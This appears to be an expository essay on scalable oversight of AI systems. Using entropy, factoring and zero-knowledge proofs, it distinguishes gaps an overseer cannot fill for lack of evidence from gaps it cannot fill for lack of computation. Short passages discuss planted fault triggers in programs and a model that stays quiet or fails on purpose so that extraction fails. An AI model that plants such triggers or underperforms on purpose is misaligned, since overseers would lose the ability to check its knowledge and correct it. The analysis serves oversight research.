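# Missing Information and Missing Computation in the Oversight of AI Systems

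## Missing information and missing computation

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its answers are correct and its actions acceptable. The overseer may be a person, a team or a weaker AI model, and often knows less than the system. The overseer may lack evidence that the system has, or may have all the evidence but lack the computation or thinking time needed to work out the answer.

One overseer supervises a system that has read a document in a sealed envelope and reports that it is a will in favour of the eldest daughter. She has not seen the document and cannot work out its contents, however long she thinks. A second overseer has a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, and the system reports that the smaller prime ends in a 7. He can see every digit, and ordinary arithmetic can in principle recover the primes from them, but no computer he could rent would finish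 the calculation in his lifetime.

The two overseers need different kinds of help. The first needs access to what is in the envelope, so someone has to open it or a second reader has to report on it. A faster computer wouldn't help her, but it would help the second overseer, as would a better algorithm or a helper who gives him the prime so that he can divide by it. More documents wouldn't help him.

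Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as giving accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for direct human understanding. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, require that an oversight mechanism stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the computation. They add that work on AI debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, has largely studied an asymmetry in computational resources, which is a problem of missing computation. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, starts instead from missing information, with a robot or software agent that has inspected a situation its human supervisor cannot directly assess. If these are the same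 problem, a method that handles either should handle both, but otherwise a guarantee for one may not help at all with the other.

Missing computation is already a practical problem. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic posted AI-assisted proofs for several long-standing mathematical problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), nobody had verified the proofs by early December, and doing so would take enormous work. A reader of a complete proof has all the evidence and lacks only the labour needed to check it.

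### Evidence, budget and entropy

Goldreich and Petrank (1997) observe in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* that what a party can compute alone depends on its information and its computing power. For an overseer, the relevant information is of two kinds. The *evidence held* is everything the overseer already has, which for a developer may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data. The *evidence obtainable* is what the overseer could still collect, with some effort or expense, by measuring, experimenting or asking. The overseer's *budget* is the amount of computation or human thinking time it can use.

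Theorists usually replace the budget with a cruder idea that does not depend on the machine. A procedure is efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² small steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Factoring a number by trying one divisor after another is not polynomial-time, because every two extra digits multiply the work by about ten. Even a polynomial-time procedure can take more money and time than an actual overseer has.

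A *witness* is a piece of data that makes a claim quick to check. For example, 53 is a witness for the claim that 3233 is not prime, since one division confirms the claim.

The remaining notion is a measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a certainty has none. The conditional entropy H(answer | evidence) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains, on average, once the evidence is known.

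Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, distinguished the two problems when he applied these measures to cryptography. In a classified memorandum, Shannon (1945) separated "theoretical secrecy", whether someone with unlimited time could solve a cipher, from "practical secrecy", how to make a cipher hard to solve although a solution is theoretically possible. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the version published in 1949, measured the first by conditional entropy, which Shannon called equivocation, and the second by the average number of man-hours needed for a solution. He looked for ciphers that would take many man-hours to solve even when the equivocation was practically zero.

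Overseers can use his two measures to tell which kind of gap they face. The gap is informational if H(answer | evidence) is above zero, because the evidence then leaves the answer undetermined however much one computes. It is computational if H(answer | evidence) is zero but finding the answer takes more computation than the overseer has available.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that entropy is defined for an idealised observer with unbounded computing power and memory, so an entropy of zero does not guarantee that anyone can find the answer. The test also requires starting probabilities. Shannon thought these would be too uncertain to be meaningful for an intercepted message between Martian invaders, and they may be similarly uncertain for an overseer facing a wholly unfamiliar system. An overseer can also lack both information and computation. For example, fifteen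 letters of a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another usually leave many possible messages, and just listing the plausible ones is laborious.

### One bit and four digits

The smallest example of a purely informational gap is a one-time pad for a single bit, which Shannon gives as a table. Two parties who expect to exchange one word, "yes" or "no", secretly toss a coin to choose a shared key, A or B. Under key A, "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1. Key B reverses this.

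An eavesdropper intercepts a 0. Either the message was "yes" and the key was A, or the message was "no" and the key was B. The coin made the keys equally likely, so the 0 favours neither reading. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand they still are, and

H(message | ciphertext) = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit,

which is all the uncertainty there was at the start. Had "yes" been 90 per cent likely, the eavesdropper would have begun with 0.47 bits and would still have 0.47. Trying every key is no help either, because the two keys produce the two possible messages and nothing singles one out.

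The number 3233 is the product of the primes 53 and 61. Prime factorizations are unique, so H(factors | 3233) is zero even before anyone computes the factors. An overseer who divides 3233 by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) needs only sixteen divisions to find them.

The entropy stays at zero when the number grows to hundreds of digits, but factoring it takes far more work. RSA, a cipher that protects much of the web, depends on this. In 1991 the company of the same name published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes. A French and American team factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020 with 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, as *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reported. Eric Lu, an engineer at the start-up Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September 2026. He used the general number field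 sieve, which is far faster than trying the primes in order, a method that would have taken more than 10¹²⁷ divisions. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the work took about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, or some $414,000, and no new mathematics. The same month Steve Weis of Anthropic factored a somewhat larger challenge number, RSA-896, with help from the AI model Claude, as Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) mentions.

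The keys now in use have at least 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost roughly four quadrillion dollars, though Cook's estimate depends on several assumptions, including the current state of factoring algorithms.

Lu posted a string of 130 digits and the words "divides RSA-260". The string was a witness that anyone could check with a single long division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. By Shannon's measure, the post added zero bits to what any holder of RSA-260 already had, because the number determined those digits, yet it saved them $414,000. Kun's essay on zero-knowledge proofs points out that, from the standpoint of information theory, all public-key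 cryptography is already broken. Goldreich and Petrank use the same kind of example to motivate a different notion, in which knowledge is what a party could not have computed alone.

The second verdict is also less certain than the first. We can prove that the pad hides the message, but the difficulty of factoring is an assumption, because nobody has proved that no fast method exists. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found one. Germany's cybersecurity agency announced a review, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard many such rumours and didn't know how much credence to give them. The paper that Anthropic published on November 30 concerned lattice-based ciphers instead, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need a quantum computer with more components than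 the observable universe has atoms. RSA remains unbroken for now, but the rumour could have been true. A new algorithm could close the second overseer's gap without any new fact about his number, whereas no algorithm could help the eavesdropper with the 0.

### Why analysis does not add information

The eavesdropper's position is an instance of a general law, the data-processing inequality. Define the mutual information between two things as the reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other: I(X;W) = H(W) − H(W | X). Suppose that a source W gives rise to data X, and that someone computes Y from X by any procedure, with or without random choices of their own. Then, in the form that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives,

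I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

The proof is short. Anyone who holds X can produce Y from it, so holding both leaves exactly as much uncertainty about W as holding X alone. Discarding X and keeping only Y cannot reduce that uncertainty. Shannon used this argument in 1949 to show that enciphering a cryptogram a second time never makes the message less uncertain to an interceptor. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), Leonid Levin proves a counterpart for individual strings, without probabilities. He comments, using "witness" in its everyday sense, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

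Under the inequality, summarising the outside of the envelope, running statistics on it or passing it to a stronger model does not reduce the first overseer's uncertainty about the will. The system's report is new evidence rather than a computation on the old, so it reduces her uncertainty to the extent that she has grounds to think the system truthful. The second overseer's uncertainty is already zero, and the inequality does not bear on how long the division will take.

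### The evidence has to be fixed first

So far the test has looked sharp. It is sharp because each example came with its evidence already settled, which real overseers seldom enjoy.

Shannon's tables for a Caesar cipher show how an interceptor goes from having too little information to having enough. The cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so there are 26 possible keys. Shannon picked a random starting point in a book, which fell inside the word "increases", and calculated the interceptor's uncertainty as the enciphered letters of "creases to" arrived one by one. Converted from his decimal digits to bits, the uncertainty was 4.1 after one letter, 3.2 after two, 2.0 after three, 0.9 after four and zero after five. After four letters, two readings remained possible, "crea" and "pern", and the wrong one, "pern", had a probability of 63 per cent. Even an interceptor with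 unlimited computing power would have guessed "pern" at that point, and would have needed a fifth letter to rule it out.

The fact stayed the same, but four letters left it undetermined and five determined it, so whether the gap was informational depends on whether the fifth letter counts as evidence. The same applies to anything one could derive from data one could collect. For example, an engineer's current files do not determine whether a new alloy cracks at −40 degrees, but those files combined with a test that a laboratory could run next week would. In symbols, H(answer | held) is above zero while H(answer | held and obtainable) is zero. The gap is therefore informational relative to the evidence held, but not once obtainable evidence is included. An overseer who reports only "we lack the information" omits the price of the test, which is what matters for the decision.

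New evidence can also turn an informational gap into a computational one without revealing anything readable. In the same November week, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy of Anthropic's unpublished paper, posted a hash of its title, according to Freedom Bunker. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text but nobody knows how to turn back into the text. Before the post, outsiders lacked the information to identify the title, like the overseer with the envelope. The hash gave them 256 bits, in all likelihood enough to single out one title among all the plausible ones, so an outsider with unlimited computing power could have tried candidates until one matched. Less than an hour later, Michael Debono posted a title with that fingerprint. The match was easy to check but didn't show whether he had closed a computational gap by searching for the title or an informational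 one by getting it from another reader.

### Black boxes and readable code

Overseers of software often face a version of this problem. Suppose a program takes 20 binary digits and returns 0 or 1, and an overseer wants to know whether any input makes it return 1. Such an input might be the trigger for a deliberately planted fault. She can submit any of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and read the output, but she cannot see the code. She starts out thinking it equally likely that there is no trigger or exactly one, which could be any input.

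A thousand replies of 0 lower her probability of a trigger from 50 per cent to 49.98 per cent and reduce her uncertainty, which started at one bit, by less than a millionth of a bit. By the data-processing inequality, further computation on those replies can't give her more information about whether a trigger exists. She can settle the question only by finding the trigger or making all million queries. If she has a limit on queries, she has an informational gap.

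Now someone gives her the source code. The code fixes the output on every input, so her conditional entropy drops to zero before she has run anything. What holds her back from here on is computation. With 20 binary digits that is hardly an obstacle, as a laptop can run a small program a million times in seconds. With 256 there are about 10⁷⁷ inputs, and deciding whether any of them produces a 1 is a form of the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The limit on queries has become a limit on computation, and for a large program she may be no nearer to an answer than before. She has gained something all the same. A clever reader can find structure in code that no list of outputs would reveal, and a helper who knows the trigger can show it to her and let her run the program once. (If there is no trigger, nobody knows a general way to supply an equally short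 proof of that.)

An AI model is a black box to an outside evaluator who can use it only through the developer's interface. The developer has the model's weights, which a machine can run even though people may not be able to read them. If nobody has tried a particular prompt, the evaluator lacks the information that determines how the model would respond, while the developer has that information but hasn't run the computation. Much the same is true of latent knowledge, which a model uses in its internal computation but does not necessarily report.

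Holland and colleagues model oversight with an oracle, a black box that answers queries but cannot be opened. The oracle stands for human judgment, search results, sensor observations and the outputs of other services. In their model, a second query on the same point can return a different answer. Human judgment has no source code to request, so a limit on queries to the judge remains a limit on information.

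A recent attack on RSA illustrates how queries can save computation without providing information. Some devices apply a secret key to any number they are sent and return the result without revealing the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a paper, not yet peer-reviewed, in which billions of such queries reduce the work of attacking a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰, a factor of about four million. The public key already determines the secret key, and therefore every reply the device will give. So in Shannon's sense, the replies contain no information about the secret key for an attacker who has the public key.

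### Four cases

So an overseer who wants to know something is in one of four positions. The table sorts them by how much uncertainty remains given the evidence the overseer has, and then by how much would remain if the overseer also had all the evidence they could obtain.

| Case | Given evidence held | With evidence obtainable added | Example | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable cheaply | Zero | Zero | The factors of 3233 | A computation within the budget |
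| Derivable at great cost | Zero | Zero | The factors of a 617-digit RSA key | A larger budget, a better algorithm or a witness |
| Obtainable at a cost | Above zero | Zero | The will in the envelope | Collecting the evidence, then whatever computation it needs |
| Not obtainable at all | Above zero | Above zero | A one-bit message after both parties have burned the pad | Nothing |

A fact's place in the table can change over time and depends on who is asking. Deriving the factors of RSA-260 cost $414,000 in August 2026, but looking them up in October took a minute. What an AI agent saw on a web page is easy to find out as long as the page or an archived copy exists, but may be impossible to find out afterwards.

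Even an overseer who has the money to close a gap may not spend it. In one region of Tong's model, the AI privately knows that its proposed action is harmful, and shutting it down would help, but a short-sighted human trusts her prior beliefs and declines to oversee. Tong attributes this avoidable harm to a failure of credible communication, because the AI's word is not enough to persuade her. A helper who has factored a large number can prove it, because a stranger can check the factors by multiplying them. The first overseer's system may be reporting the will accurately, but its report includes nothing that lets her check it this way.

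## Knowledge as what one could not have computed alone

Shannon's measure does not count the computation that Lu's post saved the holders of RSA-260, and cryptographers wanted a notion of knowledge that did. Their protocols often require one party to convince another of a claim without revealing a secret that the other cannot work out. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, proposed that a message conveys knowledge if it transmits the result of a computation that the receiver could not have performed.

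Their definition involves a *verifier*, who must run in polynomial time and wants to be sure of some claim, and a *prover*, who has more computing power or holds a witness. Both may toss coins. The verifier's *view* consists of every message in the conversation and the verifier's own coin tosses. The conversation conveys no knowledge beyond the truth of the claim if an efficient procedure, working without the prover, could have generated such views with the same probabilities. That procedure is a *zero-knowledge simulator*, and a proof that has one is a *zero-knowledge proof*. As Goldreich explains in *Zero-Knowledge*, anything one can feasibly compute from such a proof can also be feasibly computed from the claim itself.

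### Random strings and prime factors

Goldreich and Petrank use short examples to distinguish information from knowledge. In these examples, Alice has unlimited computing power, and Bob runs in polynomial time. Alice tosses a coin n times and sends Bob the results. Bob receives n bits of information, since nobody could have predicted the tosses, but he receives no knowledge, because he could have tossed a coin n times himself. If Alice sends a string of n ones instead, Bob receives neither information nor knowledge.

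Now suppose that Alice sends the prime factors of a number they both have. Bob gains no information, because the number already determined its factors. Assuming that factoring is infeasible, he gains a lot of knowledge. For instance, he can now find square roots modulo the number, which he couldn't do before. (A square root of a modulo N is a number whose square leaves the same remainder as a on division by N.)

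Bob's own random string would almost certainly differ from Alice's. This doesn't matter under the definition, because it compares the probabilities of messages and his string comes from the same distribution as hers. It would matter if Alice had used her string for something else, such as the key to a cipher.

### A proof that two graphs match

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover could show this by handing over the relabelling, but the verifier would then learn more than the fact that the graphs are isomorphic. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way to prove the fact without revealing more, and Haber (1987), in *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*, sets out the steps.

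Two graphs, G₀ and G₁, each have the points 1 to 4. G₀ has the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and G₁ has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The prover has a secret relabelling that turns G₀ into G₁ by sending 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3. One round goes as follows.

1. The prover relabels G₀ at random and sends the resulting graph, H. Suppose the random relabelling sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2. Then H has the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2.
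2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads it asks the prover to show that H matches G₀, and on tails that H matches G₁.
3. On heads, the prover sends the random relabelling. On tails, it undoes the secret relabelling and then applies the random one, so it sends the combination: 2 goes to 3, 4 to 1, 1 to 4 and 3 to 2.
4. The verifier applies the relabelling to the graph it named and checks that the result is H.

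An honest prover always passes. If the two graphs do not match, no H can match both, so a cheating prover can answer at most one of the two requests. Because it must send H before the coin flip, it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Each round uses a fresh H and a fresh coin flip, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most about one in a million.

Finding the relabelling is easy for graphs with four points, and even for large graphs it is less hard than it once seemed. László Babai announced in 2015 that he could solve graph isomorphism in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The protocol is therefore a teaching example rather than a way to protect secrets. A verifier that could find the relabelling within its budget would not need the prover. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, generalizes this: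 a prover with no computational advantage is of no use, because the verifier could play the prover's part itself.

### Simulating the conversation

Showing that the verifier gains no knowledge requires a simulator that can produce the verifier's view without the secret relabelling. The simulator guesses which graph the verifier will name, relabels that graph at random, and shows the result to the verifier's program as H. If the guess was right, the simulator can answer because it made H from that graph. Otherwise, it resets the verifier's program to its earlier state and tries again with a new H.

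Since G₀ and G₁ match, a random relabelling of one looks exactly like a random relabelling of the other. H therefore gives no clue to the simulator's guess, so the guess is right half the time, even if the verifier cheats by choosing its requests by some scheme instead of by coin flip. The simulator needs two attempts per round on average, or about 40 for 20 rounds. The conversations it keeps occur with the same probabilities as real ones.

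A cheating prover cannot use this trick, because it cannot reset a live verifier. But someone who only reads the record of a conversation cannot tell whether the prover answered in one go or a simulator discarded its failed attempts. The simulator's method would produce valid-looking records even for two graphs that do not match. Vadhan points out that anyone with a conventional written proof can convince others by copying it. A log of the graph protocol cannot be used this way, so an overseer relying on a proof of this kind has to toss the coins or trust whoever tossed them.

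The simulator must reproduce the verifier's coin tosses along with the messages. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, explain why with a protocol about a composite number, such as 3233. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and sends its square, 100. The prover, who knows the factors of 3233, replies with a random one of the four square roots of 100 modulo 3233, which are 10, 1474, 1759 and 3223.

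How much knowledge a message conveys depends on what its reader already has. Suppose the reply is 1474. An onlooker who sees 100 and 1474 learns nothing, because anyone could produce that pair by picking 1474, squaring it and taking the remainder. The verifier also has the 10. Subtracting 10 from 1474 leaves 1464, which shares the factor 61 with 3233, and Euclid's algorithm finds shared factors quickly even in huge numbers. With a 617-digit number, the same exchange would give the verifier the factors half the time.

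### Locked boxes

Goldreich and colleagues extended the result from the graph protocol's one kind of claim to every claim that has an efficiently checkable witness, assuming that secure encryption exists. Vadhan explains the construction with a colouring puzzle. The prover wants to show that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It swaps the three colours around at random, locks the colour of each point in its own box and hands over the boxes. The verifier picks a line, and the prover supplies the keys to the boxes at its two ends. The verifier sees two different colours in random order, which it could have generated itself. The puzzle covers the other claims because an efficient procedure can translate each of them into a colouring question.

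On a computer, the boxes are *commitments*, enciphered values that the sender can later open. A commitment should hide the value from the receiver and bind the sender to it. Vadhan notes that no scheme can do both against parties with unlimited computing power. If the locked box is compatible with only one value, a receiver with unlimited computing power can find that value by trying every key. If it is compatible with two, a sender with the same power can find a key for either. A designer must therefore choose whether the receiver lacks the information needed to determine the value or only the computing power.

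When the boxes bind perfectly, the verifier's view determines the prover's entire colouring, which stays secret only because opening the boxes takes too much computation. The proof is still zero-knowledge under the computational standard that Goldwasser and colleagues adopted in 1989, which requires that no efficient procedure can distinguish simulated views from real ones. Their stricter statistical standard requires that even a judge with unlimited time, given a limited number of samples, cannot distinguish them. A proof can thus convey a great deal of information but no knowledge, much as Alice's random string does.

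### When a machine knows a witness

Everyone agrees that a public RSA key has two prime factors, so proving that they exist would be pointless. But a bank might want evidence that the party it is communicating with knows them. Feige, Fiat and Shamir developed proofs of such knowledge in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, in which people prove their identity by showing that they know something.

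It is not obvious what it means for a machine to know something. Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a machine that picks two primes, multiplies them, erases the primes and outputs the product. They proposed informally that the machine knew the factors if an observer who had monitored it throughout could use it to compute them, if necessary by running it again with altered contents. They thought it too narrow to ask whether the primes were ever written at a particular place in its memory.

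*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) made this precise. A prover knows a witness if an efficient procedure, the *extractor*, can obtain the witness by running the prover repeatedly. In the graph protocol, the extractor lets the prover send H, asks for the match with G₀ and records the answer. It then resets the prover to the moment after it sent H and asks for the match with G₁. In the example above, point 1 of G₀ and point 2 of G₁ both go to point 3 of H, so the secret relabelling sends 1 to 2, and the other three points work the same way. The verifier cannot do this, because in a live conversation the prover answers only one of the two requests for each H.

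A prover with no knowledge can pass a single round half the time, a baseline that Bellare and Goldreich call the *knowledge error*. Success above this baseline is evidence of knowledge. For example, a prover that passes 60 per cent of rounds must be able to answer both requests for at least a fifth of its graphs H, since it would otherwise pass less often. The extractor therefore needs to try at most five graphs on average. Extraction may take longer when the prover convinces the verifier less often. Bellare and Goldreich built this trade-off into their definition because earlier definitions required too little of provers that seldom succeed. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) also requires that giving the proof take the prover about as long as extraction would.

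### Measuring knowledge in bits

In their 1985 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues made the first attempt to measure how much knowledge a conversation conveys, using the simulator's success rate. They describe a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If he could type up the conversation at home, with each possible conversation as likely as it would be on the telephone, the call gives him zero bits of knowledge. If he has a 1/4 chance of producing an honest conversation, the officer may be giving him as much as two bits, since 1/4 is 2⁻². If his chance is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, he should call immediately.

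The measure does not appear in the 1989 version. Goldreich and Petrank illustrate its flaw using a prover that half the time reveals a route visiting every point of a graph exactly once, and otherwise sends nothing. Such a route can be extremely hard to find, but a simulator that always sends nothing is right half the time, so the measure counts one bit. It counts the same for a prover that only reports whether a route exists.

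Goldreich and Petrank prefer to measure how much outside help could replace the interaction. An interaction conveys at most k bits of knowledge if a helper could have sent the verifier at most k bits and enabled it to compute everything that the interaction enabled it to compute. The factors of a 2,048-bit key therefore convey at most 1,024 bits, because the helper can send one prime and the verifier can find the other by division. Goldreich and Petrank also repaired the success-rate idea by counting only the fraction of a simulator's output that faithfully reproduces the real conversation, and proved that this measure agrees with the helper measure to within a few bits.

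By contrast, they rejected a measure based on the length of a hint written in advance. In one of their protocols, Alice sends a single bit, yet no hint of reasonable length would let Bob simulate the exchange. A hint must be fixed before Bob tosses any coins, but a helper can answer questions he asks afterward.

Small amounts of knowledge sometimes add up. Suppose Bob chooses squares modulo his number N, and for each one Alice returns the last binary digit of a square root. Each answer gives him at most one bit of knowledge, but as many answers as N has binary digits, 2,048 for the key above, are enough for him to factor N. The knowledge does not add up if Alice instead sends Bob numbers of a special type, which make up half of the candidates he can generate but which he cannot recognise. The first gives him about one bit, since a guess would succeed half the time. A second gives him nothing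 more, because he can make others himself by multiplying the first by random squares.

### Three messages

If knowledge is simply whatever the verifier could not have produced, the definition might seem to erase the line between missing information and missing computation. Three messages to an overseer put this to the test:

- **The coin toss.** The sender tosses a coin and reports "heads". Nothing else depends on the coin.
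- **The factorization.** The sender reports the prime factors of a 617-digit number that the overseer also has.
- **The private fact.** Yesterday the sender put a coin in a sealed box, heads up, and today reports "heads". The overseer has no other evidence about the box.

An efficient simulator can reproduce the coin toss by tossing a coin. As far as anyone knows, it cannot reproduce the factorization. It cannot reproduce the private fact either, because the truthful report is always "heads", while a simulator without access to the box can only guess and is wrong half the time. So the coin toss conveys no knowledge, and the other two messages do.

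The original definition did not cover sealed boxes. Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted their approach with theories in which people learn of a private event, such as a coin toss that only some of them saw. In their approach, the verifier gains knowledge about an input that both parties can inspect, and anyone with enough computing power could find the factors of such an input. They also gave the simulator the prover's program, so a fact written into the program would not be hidden from the simulator.

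A message can also convey private facts when the parties have private inputs, as they do in Haber's version. His simulator gets the receiver's own input and may query an oracle once for the answer that the protocol is supposed to deliver. The oracle supplies that answer in the same way whether the receiver lacked the evidence for it or only the time to work it out. The charge of blurring is fair to this extent, since one cannot tell from the amount of knowledge in a message which kind of help the receiver needed.

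An overseer can still apply Shannon's test alongside the simulator's. The table gives the results of both for each message and has an extra column for a simulator with unlimited time.

| Message | Uncertainty before it arrives | Efficient simulator | Simulator with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 bit | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Factorization | 0 bits | Fails | Succeeds |
| Private fact | 1 bit | Fails | Fails |

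Entropy alone groups the private fact with the coin toss, and efficient simulation alone groups it with the factorization. Using both distinguishes all three. The last column shows that simulation theory can also separate missing information from missing computation if we vary the computational budget. Varying the budget is natural because Goldwasser and colleagues defined knowledge relative to a model of computation with specified resources. Anything that still cannot be produced with unlimited resources is missing information.

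Whether a coin toss counts as a private fact depends on what else its outcome affects. In the one-bit pad described earlier, the key and the ciphertext are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the eavesdropper could have imitated either one by tossing a coin herself. With both she can read the message, and she could not have produced a matching pair without already knowing it. The two disclosures therefore give her one bit of information together, though neither gives her any alone. Goldwasser and colleagues allowed for such cases in 1989 by giving the verifier an extra input, which represents whatever it already has, including the record of earlier conversations. The simulation has to work with that input too.

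### Knowledge with and without a budget

Epistemic logic, the formal study of statements about knowledge, uses a different definition, in which an agent knows a fact if it is true in every state of the world that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. By that standard, anyone who has a number knows its factors. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, call this *implicit knowledge* and object that the definition ignores the computation needed to find the answer.

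They therefore define *relative knowledge*, which is knowledge relative to a particular efficient procedure. The procedure takes as input only what the agent sees, and it must output either a correct answer or a question mark. The agent knows the answer relative to that procedure if the procedure outputs an answer. One advantage of this definition is that it allows for accidental knowledge. A prover that cannot find square roots in general may happen to have the right one stored, and a procedure can check this by squaring the stored number and comparing the result with the number whose root is wanted.

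Relative knowledge implies implicit knowledge. If the procedure gives an answer in one state, it gives the same answer in every state that looks the same, and since it is never wrong, that answer is correct in all of them. The converse fails for the factors of large numbers, unless someone finds a fast way to compute them. Implicit knowledge corresponds to a conditional entropy of zero, and relative knowledge also requires that the answer be computable within the budget. The logicians' two notions therefore distinguish missing information from missing computation, which the simulation test does not do.

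Fischer and Zuck could not express in their logic what a verifier does *not* learn from a zero-knowledge proof. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, defined interactive proofs in terms of what they called practical knowledge, but they too left open whether any formula about knowledge holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, found such a formula and showed that variants of it capture proofs of knowledge and other concepts related to the original definition. A logic of what agents know can therefore express what cryptographers mean by "knowledge", once the logic takes account of the computation required.

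### What an extractor cannot establish

The extractor might seem to offer a test of what an AI model knows. A developer can copy a model, reset it and ask it a different question from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a human expert. Suppose the model claims to know an input that triggers a hidden fault in a program. The developer can rerun the model until it outputs such an input, then run the program on that input. If the fault appears, the developer has learned that a trigger exists and that the model could supply it.

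With the will, by contrast, a model may give the answer "the eldest daughter" on every run, whether it has read the will or is repeating a guess. An extractor succeeds if its output stands in the right relation to the input. The factors of a number must multiply to that number, which the overseer can check. An answer about the will must match what the will says, and the overseer can't check that because the will is in a sealed envelope.

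Bellare and Goldreich do not require the relation to be efficiently checkable, although relations with checkable witnesses are their main case. One could define an extractor for sealed wills, but an overseer who had not opened the envelope could not confirm that the extractor worked. A report of what a web page showed last Tuesday and a prediction that a new alloy will crack in the cold also lack witnesses that the overseer can check from a desk.

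Short answers cause a further problem. If the question is whether the eldest daughter inherits, and she does, a one-line program that prints "yes" gives the correct answer without running the model. The formal definition rules this out by requiring a single extractor that works for every input, but many questions that matter to an overseer concern one case. The definition also allows the extractor more time the less often the prover convinces the verifier, and sets no time limit if the prover never does. A model that keeps quiet or always fails on purpose never convinces the verifier, so a failed extraction does not show that the model is ignorant.

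An overseer with a thousand similar envelopes could open fifty at random and see how often the model was right. That would be good evidence about the other 950, but it would come from opening envelopes rather than rerunning the model, and it would be weak evidence about a different kind of envelope.

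## Measuring information for a reader with limited computation

Shannon's entropy measures an overseer's missing information in bits. If missing computation could be measured on the same scale, the overseer could compare the two. The standard theories of knowledge and probability cannot provide such a measure, because they assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its evidence, however long the derivation. Under this assumption, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*, an agent is never missing computation.

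### A bet on a digit of pi

Under the logicians' definition of implicit knowledge, every agent implicitly knows every theorem, because a theorem is true in every possible state of the world. This result is called logical omniscience. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Parikh (2007) calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual starting points for reasoning about whole numbers, should know everything that follows from them. He finds the same puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. The conclusion of a deduction is already implicit in its premises, so it is hard to say what anyone learns by deducing it.

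Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised the problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize is $10 and the computation costs $1,000. A sensible bettor skips the computation and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. But pi has the same digits in every possible state of the world, so under the theory she must give the correct digit a probability of one. Her uncertainty is therefore zero by Shannon's measure, but log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, judging by the odds she accepts.

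Robert Stalnaker argued in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) that we cannot avoid the problem by crediting agents only with the beliefs they have explicitly stored. Someone with a vast store of sentences in memory may need a long search to find one of them. Yet she can see at once that 4,001 is larger than 3,998, even though she never stored that sentence. If believing something means being able to use it when the question comes up, she believes the sentence she derived but may not believe the one she stored. Retrieving and deriving are both computations on what she already has, and both raise the same problem of access.

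Stalnaker's argument extends the computational gap to include search. An overseer with ten million logged messages may have the one that proves misconduct and still not find it within its computational budget. The entropy given the logs is zero and no deduction is needed, but without finding the message, the overseer can't establish the misconduct.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes standard Bayesianism as assuming that everything is instantly accessible. He would like a model that avoids this assumption without committing to how the agent's mind is built, but he doubts that one exists. Each measure below makes such a commitment by specifying either a limit on the reader's computation or a set of procedures the reader can carry out.

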